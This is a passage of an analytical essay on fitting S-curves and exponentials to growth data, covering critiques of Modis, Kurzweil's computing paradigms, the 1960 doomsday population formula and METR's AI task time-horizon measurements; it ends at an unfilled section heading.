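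Real growth need not be logistic, and if it isn't, even perfect data can fail to show where it will stop. Sandberg and colleagues write the speed of growth as k × H(y) × y, where y is the current level and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. In a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the beginning. But H could stay at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, and then fall. Below that level the curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many exact measurements there would not reveal the ceiling.

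Early adoption data can easily fail to predict how a technology will spread, because the first users are enthusiasts and the rest of the population may behave differently. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Case numbers in the two epidemics were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged widely.

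The mathematician John Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested an easier case, in which the data were known to be logistic. He generated 16 points with random errors of about 5% of the ceiling and used standard software to estimate the ceiling, whose true value was 1. The test was still severe, because errors of that size are larger than the earliest values. With data up to 12% of the ceiling, or even up to the midpoint, the software found no solution, and adding more points did not help. The fits succeeded when the data extended later, with estimates ranging from 0.83 to 1.70 for data up to 88% of the ceiling and from 0.90 to 1.18 for data up to 95%.

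When software does find a solution, the estimated ceiling tends to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves usually place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They therefore advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a rising trend will often conclude that growth is about to slow, regardless of when they fit it.

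Knowing something about the process, such as its growth rate, helps in estimating the ceiling. In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a true ceiling of 1 from five noisy points before the midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate was 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they had assumed at the outset that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so an analyst with no data would have given the right answer.

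### Modis's case for a nearby ceiling

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) asked how far up an S-curve a knee could be, rather than estimating the ceiling from data.

He starts from the premise that natural growth is logistic, because its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much is left to grow. One of his headings reads "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves". He agrees that an exponential has no knee in the mathematical sense, but offers a definition he thinks Kurzweil could accept, in which the knee is the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society.

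Modis estimates the earliest and latest points on an S-curve at which the knee can occur. He judges that growth no longer looks exponential once the matching exponential is 15% above the S-curve, which happens at 13% of the ceiling. The knee must come before then, so at least a sevenfold increase remains after it. He also argues that a process below about 10% of its final size cannot have a serious impact, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the grown tree's height is still vulnerable to rabbits. His historical examples lower this figure to 7%, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase. If the present is the knee, as Kurzweil says, technology can grow to only 7 to 14 times today's level, which Modis considers too little for a Singularity.

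The 7% figure comes from American oil production. An exponential fits cumulative production since 1859 as well as an S-curve does until 1951, when the total had reached about 20% of the S-curve's fitted ceiling. Modis puts the knee in the early 1930s, when the total was at 7% of the ceiling and cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport. For world population, he puts the knee around 1850, at 8% of the ceiling.

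Modis's third example is Moore's law, for which he counted the transistors on Intel microprocessors. Gordon Moore expected three more doublings, so Modis reasoned that the final count would be at most eight times the current one. That puts the chips of Modis's day at 12.5% of the ceiling or more. Modis also pointed out that the quoted doubling time had lengthened from one year in 1965 to eighteen months and then to two years. But Moore had made the last of these changes by 1975, and by Modis's account the doubling time then held steady for nearly four decades.

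### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

If growth still looks exponential, the p/(1 − p) formula implies that the ceiling must be at least seven times higher than the current level, but the growth is equally compatible with a ceiling seven thousand times higher. Only the claim that nothing below 7 or 10% of its final size can matter much sets a maximum on future growth, and that claim has no mathematical support.

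Inferring that a technology's ceiling is near because its impact is already large also assumes the point in dispute, that large impacts occur only near ceilings. A technology's impact depends on its present size, so a server farm affects the economy in the same way whether computing will later grow tenfold or a millionfold. Modis's supporting cases are not independent evidence, because he fitted a ceiling first and then chose the date of the knee by judgement. The transistor curve is not independent evidence either, because he constrained it to level off by the late 2020s.

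One of Modis's own fits contradicts the rule. When he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion people, more than a hundred times higher than the one from data since 1900. He considered this closer to fiction than to forecasting and gave an uncertainty of up to 75%, but he did not rule out humanity reaching such numbers one day. If it did, the six billion people alive in 2000 would have been about 0.3% of the final total, and the 10% rule would wrongly imply that they could not yet have had a serious impact on the world.

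Kurzweil replied, in a comment published with Modis's chapter, that his own book makes the same point about S-curves and that most of Modis's examples were irrelevant because they did not concern information technology. He also did not accept the number of Internet users or of transistors on a chip as a basic measure. "Obviously the number of people doing anything is going to saturate", he wrote. He estimated that physics would allow his own measure, calculations per second per dollar, to improve by a further factor of trillions.

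On that measure, the rule of 7 to 14 has failed. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing was approaching its knee, and he later reported that computing power per dollar had grown about 11,200-fold since then. If the 2005 level had been at least 7% of the ceiling, growth could not have exceeded about fourteenfold. If Modis replied that 2005 was not the knee, his rule would give no limit for any particular year until someone knew the ceiling.

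In a comment on the same chapter, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, said the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. A fourteenfold increase could be trivial or decisive, depending on where that threshold lies, so even a correct estimate of the ceiling would not settle whether a Singularity can happen.

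### How the 2012 forecasts turned out

Modis also claimed that saturation was already under way. In his clearest forecast, he wrote that Internet use had reached its ceiling of 72% of the population in the United States, would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, and would go from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years in the rest of the world. He expected a new S-curve to begin after roughly a decade of slow growth, as poorer countries built the necessary infrastructure.

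According to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, now use the Internet. That implies a world population of about 8.3 billion, of whom about 800 million live in the United States and the European Union. Even if all of them are online, so are 5.5 billion of the other 7.5 billion people, or 73%. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts Internet use in 2025 at between 88 and 93% in Europe and the Americas, 77% in Asia and the Pacific, 70% in the Arab states and 36% in Africa, so even the least connected region has passed 33%.

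The new S-curve that Modis expected doesn't account for the forecast's error. If use outside the West had reached 33% in 2022, it would have had to rise by ten percentage points a year to reach 73% in 2026. The worldwide figure rose by only two points in the past year. Modis fitted a ceiling that was far too low, although the quantity already had an obvious one, 100% of the population.

The transistor forecast failed too. Modis thought that Intel's Poulson processor, due in 2012, favoured his S-curve over the exponential. Intel gave its transistor count as 3.1 billion, and the highest ceiling Modis allowed was eight times that, or about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a 2021 processor on a single piece of silicon, has 57 billion by Apple's count, more than double that ceiling. Doubling every two years from Poulson would have given about 70 billion by then, so growth was somewhat slower than Moore's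 law. The two chips come from different manufacturers, which matters for small differences but hardly for one of this size.

Modis compared how well an exponential and an S-curve fit inflation-adjusted US GDP, using χ², a measure of misfit that weighs each error against the expected error. The exponential scored 3,250 and the S-curve 1,112. He concluded that the economy had almost reached the S-curve's midpoint and that growth would slow from 2013 onward. But a good fit normally scores about 1 per data point, or about 80 for annual figures since 1929, so both curves fit poorly. The S-curve, which has an extra adjustable constant, fits somewhat better.

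A logistic curve is symmetrical, so it should rise as much in the eleven years after its midpoint as in the eleven years before. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US GDP rose by about $3.3 trillion from 2002 to 2013 and by about $5.5 trillion from 2013 to 2024, in 2017 dollars. The earlier period includes a deep recession, which exaggerates the contrast, but there is no sign of the decline that Modis expected. He was right that a single exponential does not describe the whole record, since growth averaged about 3.5% a year between 1947 and 2000 and about 2.4% between 2013 and 2024. A falling growth rate can mean that GDP is approaching a ceiling or that it has settled into slower exponential growth.

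Even American oil, his model case, departed from the curve. If cumulative production is logistic, yearly production must keep falling after the midpoint. American production fell for decades after its 1970 peak, but it rose again once drillers learned to extract oil from shale. The Energy Information Administration reports 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, compared with 9.6 million in 1970.

Modis made at least one successful forecast with an S-curve. He fitted the curve to data up to 1988, and it put the ceiling for AIDS at 2.3% of all American deaths, when many experts feared far worse. Deaths followed the curve until 1995 and then declined as treatment improved. S-curve forecasts can therefore work, but their fit to past data does not show which ones will.

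### The population explosion that ended in November 2026

The opposite mistake is to extend an accelerating curve beyond the conditions that produced it. Von Foerster and colleagues did this in 1960 with a formula for world population:

population in billions = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula came from a theory of population growth. Animals that cannot communicate compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that because people can cooperate, a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits and so grow faster. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The date at which the formula gives an infinite population had a margin of error of only five and a half years. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted that date to within 30 years and Charlemagne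 to within 300.

The table compares the formula with UN estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed to be coming true. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

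The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula gives an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, or 1.8% in 1970 and 2.5% in 1987. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1.8% by 1987. Population was above the formula's value in 1960, which concealed the slowdown for about two decades. A check on a forecast of accelerating growth therefore needs to compare growth rates as well as levels. The difference between the two measures also explains how Korotayev could date the departure to the early 1970s and Yakovenko to about 2000.

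The formula's success over two thousand years did not show that the cause of that success would persist. The formula holds only if more people always mean faster growth per person, but people in richer and more urban societies chose to have fewer children, even though food supplies were growing. *End of the world in 2026?* criticises the model for leaving out finite resources, but this change in behaviour did more than any shortage to end the acceleration. The 1960 paper itself contained a sign of the formula's limits, since running it backward gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

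### Plateaus called too early

Forecasters who expected growth to level off have also made large errors. The blogger Scott Alexander collects several in his Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but objects to the inference that the bend must be close.

One of his cases is solar power. In its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that new installations would level off at about their current rate. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted about 51 gigawatts of new capacity in 2015 and 597 gigawatts in 2024, a doubling roughly every two and a half years. Alexander exaggerates when he writes that deployment grew at the same rate every year, since installations barely increased in 2018, when China cut its subsidies. But a forecaster who took that pause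 for the start of a plateau would have been badly wrong.

The agency's main scenarios show what would follow from the policies that governments have adopted or announced, and the agency does not call any of its scenarios forecasts. This explains much of the error, but it doesn't make the scenarios better guides to the future, because governments kept adding support and falling prices made solar attractive even without that support.

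In many countries where birth rates were falling, UN demographers projected that the decline would soon slow, but birth rates kept falling. The decline must end at some point, since births cannot go below zero. It may have ended in South Korea, where official statistics show 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and 0.75 in 2024, but Alexander notes that it continues in Chile and Colombia. Like the formula of 1960, the UN projections overestimated population, but the formula did so because it assumed that acceleration would last.

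Alexander puts first in his list a sigmoid that a Wharton team fitted to AI data in early 2026. Sandberg and colleagues add peak oil and COVID-19. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. At least ten times as many infections had occurred by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

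These cases show that S-curve forecasts can fail repeatedly in the same direction, but not how often such forecasts fail in general, since Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed. A fair count would start from forecasts chosen before anyone knew the results, and would include trends that did stop, such as the airspeed record. That record rose through several generations of engine, reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in the 1970s, and has stayed there.

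### Expecting a trend to last as long again

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that an observer probably does not arrive at a special moment. Suppose that a trend has lasted a years and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its total lifetime. Then

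chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x)

Setting x equal to a gives one-half, so the median remaining time equals the time elapsed. Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI scaling since 2019. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. He treats any change in the trend's shape as an end, including an acceleration, so the chance of a plateau within two years would be lower.

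For a trend seven years old, the rule puts the middle half of the probability between 2.3 and 21 more years, and the middle 90% between about four months and 133 years. These ranges are too wide to justify confidence either that a plateau is imminent or that the trend will last another decade.

The result also depends on when the trend began, and the rule provides no way to choose a start date. If the trend began in 2017, which Alexander mentions as an alternative, the chance of a change within two years falls to 18%. If a new training method started the current trend only two years ago, the chance is 50%.

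The present is not a random moment in a trend's life, because people examine a curve closely when it has become steep or alarming, and such moments could cluster late in the trend. Sandberg and colleagues mention the kind of reasoning that treats the present as a random moment, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made well known, and recommend caution, citing published critiques.

A deeper problem is that, for exponential growth, the rule gives very different answers when applied to time and to size, though both guesses are supposed to rest on ignorance alone. Sandberg and colleagues describe how someone who knows nothing about a ceiling could arrive at the guess that the final level will be twice the present one. If a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, it has grown 128-fold. Expecting the trend to last another seven years means expecting another 128-fold increase, while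 expecting the final level to be twice the current one leaves room for only one more doubling. Sandberg and colleagues add that the guess about size fits S-curves poorly, because they spend most of their time near the bottom or the top and relatively little near the middle.

Alexander agrees with Sandberg and colleagues that it is better to model what drives the growth and what could stop it. For example, in a simple epidemic model where people mix at random, an outbreak passes its peak once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is between 1.5 and 3, that share is between 33% and 67%. This estimate is rough, but an early curve of case numbers alone would leave a much wider range. For the airspeed record, an engineer could have calculated the limit of the engines, and an economist could have asked whether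 any government would pay for the next kind.

Modelling causes does not guarantee a good forecast, however. The International Energy Agency had a detailed model of the energy system, but extending the past trend in solar installations would have been more accurate. Its scenarios made wrong assumptions about policy and cost, which a smooth output curve does not reveal. A forecaster who predicts a plateau should therefore name the limiting factor, the level at which it takes hold and the date when growth at the current rate would reach that level. Hubbert's successors could name the factor, a finite amount of oil, but they repeatedly underestimated how much of it people could extract.

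## Whether a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off

A forecaster can correctly identify one method's limit and still be wrong about the quantity being forecast if another method takes over. The law of accelerating returns depends on such takeovers. They also connect the knee of the curve to the paradigm shift rate, because a curve can keep rising past its supposed knee only if paradigm shifts come often enough.

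### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought in 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He sorts the machines into five paradigms. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 US census, and relay machines helped wartime codebreakers. A vacuum-tube computer predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS in 1952. Computers made of separate transistors were used in the first space launches, and integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip, made the personal computer possible. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

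The chart is good evidence that computing can keep improving after one method reaches its limit. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, and growth had already persisted through four changes of method. But four transitions are a small sample, and they all come from a field where growth had continued.

### The end of Moore's law

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He expected a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits, to keep price-performance growing.

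Transistor counts kept rising after 2019, but more slowly. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, put 54 billion transistors on its largest single piece of silicon in 2020 and 104 billion in 2024. At that rate, the count doubles in a little over four years, compared with two under Moore's law. Kurzweil was right that the law would falter, but transistors kept shrinking.

Price-performance also kept growing. The best recent data are on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and now run most AI. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 GPU models released since 2007. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, calculated the price-performance of 24 kinds of AI chip.

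| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips sold 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic on the same GPUs | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size on the same GPUs | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth on the same GPUs | 8% | 9.2 years |

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that computing per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing after the best years of Moore's law, as Kurzweil predicted. However, it now doubles about every two years, the rate his chart shows for the 1950s, rather than every year or faster.

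This difference has delayed one of Kurzweil's best-known predictions. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain, which he then put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, around 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought about 3.5 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, nearly 600 times less. Allowing for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve the gap. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, $1,000 would reach his figure in the late 2030s. The lowest of his later estimates for the brain, 10^14 calculations per second, is close to what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025.

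The gains in arithmetic came mainly from specialised hardware rather than from three-dimensional construction, the paradigm that Kurzweil had called obvious. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and circuits for multiplying small matrices in 2017, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit these changes with raising 16-bit speed about tenfold. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's top chips, which matters for scientific simulation, has fallen since 2022. Three-dimensional construction has been used mostly in memory, where manufacturers stack chips on top of each other, and memory per dollar has improved slowly.

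Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles the number of operations per second, but 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching one. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, which offsets the gain from shorter numbers, so its 49% a year reflects other improvements.

GPUs had their own market in computer graphics before they became the main hardware for AI, much as transistors had one in portable radios. A historian could call GPUs the sixth paradigm or, because they are still integrated circuits, a late stage of the fifth. If every change that keeps the line rising counts as a paradigm shift, the law can't be proved wrong.

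Progress within this stage has also been uneven. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Someone looking only at the curve in mid-2024 could have concluded that progress had leveled off, although NVIDIA had already announced Blackwell.

### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

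Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but not that the series can continue indefinitely. He argues that small S-curves make up a larger one, the envelope, which eventually levels off too. His examples are the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and Italian railways, which spread in three waves. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a survey of the field cited here as *Forecasting* (2020), repeats the idea but relies on Modis for it, so it adds no independent support.

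Both examples had a visible ceiling, since there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so much railway. For computing, the envelope's ceiling is at least as hard to estimate from early data as the ceiling of a single S-curve. Kurzweil also accepts that computing has a final limit, so the two men disagree only about how high it is.

Modis proposes a way to find a technology's position on the envelope without knowing its ceiling. In his construction, the small S-curves are longest and largest near the envelope's midpoint and become shorter and smaller towards both ends. Once life cycles have shrunk to 30% of the longest, the technology is at 87% of its ceiling. He imagines a dock worker who notices that the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before and can conclude that the technology is nearly exhausted.

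Modis reads faster turnover as a sign of exhaustion, while Kurzweil reads it as a sign of acceleration. An analyst can't tell which reading is right just by counting new methods, and also needs to know how much each one adds. Ten new methods that each improve performance by 5% yield less than one that doubles it.

The rule failed when Modis applied it to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and the next two versions lasted just over half as long. He therefore put the technology at 69 to 80% of its ceiling in 2012 and expected it to finish by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, lasted more than six years before Windows 11 appeared, which was longer than XP had lasted. By his rule, that would move the midpoint of the envelope more than a decade later.

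### When no successor arrives

The official airspeed record stopped rising after one change of paradigm, from propellers to jets. It rose from 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 755 in 1939, when propeller aircraft were nearing their limit. Jets raised it to 976 in 1945 and about 3,330 in 1965, so it doubled roughly every nine years between 1906 and 1965. In July 1976 Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew a Lockheed SR-71 at 3,529.56 kilometres an hour. *Eldon Joersz* (2016), published by the FAI, which certifies aviation records, reported that their record still stood, and nobody has beaten it since. If the record had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would now exceed 300,000 kilometres an hour, more than ten times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

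In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander counts three or four generations of engine and says that the last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The official FAI entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, lists the SR-71's engine as a turbojet. The rocket-powered X-15 flew faster, carrying a pilot at more than 7,200 kilometres an hour in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with a scramjet, which burns fuel in a supersonic airflow, passed 10,000 in 2004. Larger aircraft launched both in mid-air, so neither was a practical replacement for the SR-71. Alexander's other explanation, that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to go further, fits these facts better.

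Kurzweil expects pressure for a successor to build as a method levels off, but that pressure depends on demand. Spy satellites could do much of the SR-71's work, so governments had less reason to pay for a faster aircraft. Kurzweil could fairly answer that faster aircraft, unlike faster computers, do little to help engineers design their successors. But computing still needs buyers. Epoch AI puts the price of NVIDIA's GB300 chip at 5.5 times the launch price of its 2016 predecessor, the P100, adjusted for inflation. Customers paid because the GB300 was about 200 times as powerful.

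Particle accelerators are another case of succession. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes their rising energy mainly to new technologies, not to improvements in existing machines. It also argues that a breakthrough is likely as growth approaches a steady state, because nothing else could prevent growth from levelling off. This does not follow, because a breakthrough may not happen even if it is the only way to restore growth. The highest collision energy rose from 1.8 trillion electronvolts in 1986 to 13.6 trillion in 2022, doubling only about every twelve years.

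A plateau can still make a successor more likely by changing what researchers work on. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that AI companies are mostly content to enlarge their current systems, but would all search hard for a new paradigm if that stopped working. The extra effort should shorten the wait, but if the search begins only when growth stops, there will be a gap before it produces results.

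### A product of S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a theorem about multiplying S-curves. Alexander criticised this Wharton team's fit to AI data, but the theorem does not depend on that fit. It assumes that total capability is the product of several components, each following an S-curve, and that the curves have the same steepness and evenly spaced midpoints. Kurzweil makes a similar assumption when he says that independent innovations multiply each other's effects.

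On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the slope of the total is the sum of the components' slopes. If p is the share of its ceiling that a component has reached, and its initial growth rate is 1, then

growth rate of the total = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ... + (1 − pₖ)

A component adds nearly 1 to the total growth rate while it is far below its midpoint, one-half at the midpoint, and almost nothing near its ceiling. The total is therefore roughly the number of components still growing, so it starts near k and falls by about 1 as each component levels off.

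Suppose that three components each double once per period at first and reach their midpoints at periods 10, 20 and 30. The total begins with three doublings per period. The rate falls to two by period 15, one by period 25 and almost zero by period 35. Ge and colleagues call the middle phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds faster than exponential, but their formula describes growth that keeps slowing:

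total ≈ e^(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

Here x is time and α is the spacing between midpoints. The exponent is a parabola that flattens as x approaches kα, the last midpoint. After that point, the total is at least a quarter of its final ceiling.

All the components in the theorem grow from the beginning, so the growth rate can only fall. A new paradigm, however, contributes nothing until it takes off. We can represent this by having each component multiply the total by a factor that starts at 1, doubles once per period after taking off, and levels off at 1,024. Ge and colleagues use such a factor for reasoning, a recent addition to AI models, when they fit their model to data. The table shows how many times the total doubles in each stretch of ten periods.

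| Three components | Periods 0–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All growing from the start, as in the theorem | 29 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Taking off at periods 0, 10 and 20 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Taking off at periods 0, 10 and 30 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

When each successor takes off on time, growth is close to exponential for thirty periods, as Kurzweil says. Growth nearly stops and then resumes if the third takes off ten periods late. The two cases differ by only about 3% at period 15, so even a forecaster with good data could not tell then which one would follow.

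Ge and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that components multiply, which fits some kinds of progress better than others. Better chips and better programs multiply each other's effects, but transistors replaced vacuum tubes rather than multiplying their effects. After a replacement, the new method's ceiling sets the limit, and the old method's gains no longer count.

### Evidence about the next paradigm

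Ge and colleagues conclude that only knowledge of the field can show whether another breakthrough will come. For a method that replaces another, the forecaster needs a named candidate, its present performance and its growth rate. If the old method is R times better today, and the doubling times of the old and new methods are D₁ and D₂, then

time to overtake = log₂ R / (1/D₂ − 1/D₁)

A new method that starts at 1% of the old method's level and doubles every year catches up in 6.6 years if the old method has stopped improving. If the old method still doubles every two years, catching up takes 13.3 years. The new method's ceiling also matters, because one that levels off at twice the old ceiling adds only one doubling. Someone must also be willing to pay for the new method until it catches up.

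The dates of past takeovers can't replace this information. Going by Kurzweil's examples, electromechanical calculators led for about fifty years, and relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors for roughly five to fifteen years each. Someone who extended that pattern in 1970 would have expected a successor to the integrated circuit by the early 1980s, but integrated circuits still lead after about sixty years.

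Kurzweil's candidate for the sixth paradigm was carbon nanotube circuits, which already worked in laboratories. He calculated that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than the human brain. He gave no price or rate of improvement for them, so readers could not tell from his estimate when they would overtake silicon, and twenty-five years later they still have not.

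## Fitting curves to the length of tasks AI can do

Much of the current argument about whether AI is growing exponentially or along an S-curve concerns one chart. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published it in March 2025 and kept adding models until May 2026. The chart plots the length of task each AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, and the points lie close to an exponential curve. In February 2026 a team at the Wharton School fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the inflection point eight months earlier.

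### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) covers 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. One very slow attempt raises this average less than it would raise the ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

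Each AI system then tries every task about eight times, and a program scores the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. The chance of success is one-half when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long. This curve is also logistic, but it plots success against the logarithm of task length, not calendar time, so its shape doesn't indicate whether progress will level off.

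A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system works on them, which is usually much less time than a person would need. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

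The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. Across 12 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 (two seconds) to o3 in April 2025 (110 minutes), the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, around mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues also tried a hyperbola and a straight line fitted to the horizon in minutes instead of its logarithm, and both fitted much worse.

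They trust the slope more than any single horizon. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the line would move up without getting steeper.

### The series up to May 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This was mostly because the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The models had not changed, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate of the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

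| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026, when METR added it | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 come from the enlarged suite and predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure includes the correction, which lowered it from about 14.5 hours. The lower limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

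When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to forecast the market for software, follows METR's rule of excluding models above that limit from the fit. The series ends because METR ran short of hard tasks, so its end is not evidence of a slowdown.

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. By January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. For a model that succeeds at most of the tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

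Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, measured this dependence in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks that the model had done well on.

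Errors in the task lengths also matter most for the longest tasks. Barry estimates that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks are listed among the longest only because someone guessed too high, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though he stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

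Even when horizons were shorter, a few tasks could decide the result. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, the blogger shash42 points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

An error of a factor of two moves a point by one doubling. That is small compared with the 14 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6, so the series is good evidence of rapid growth over seven years. It is much weaker evidence of a bend near the end, which would depend on the few points with the largest errors.

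### The Wharton sigmoid

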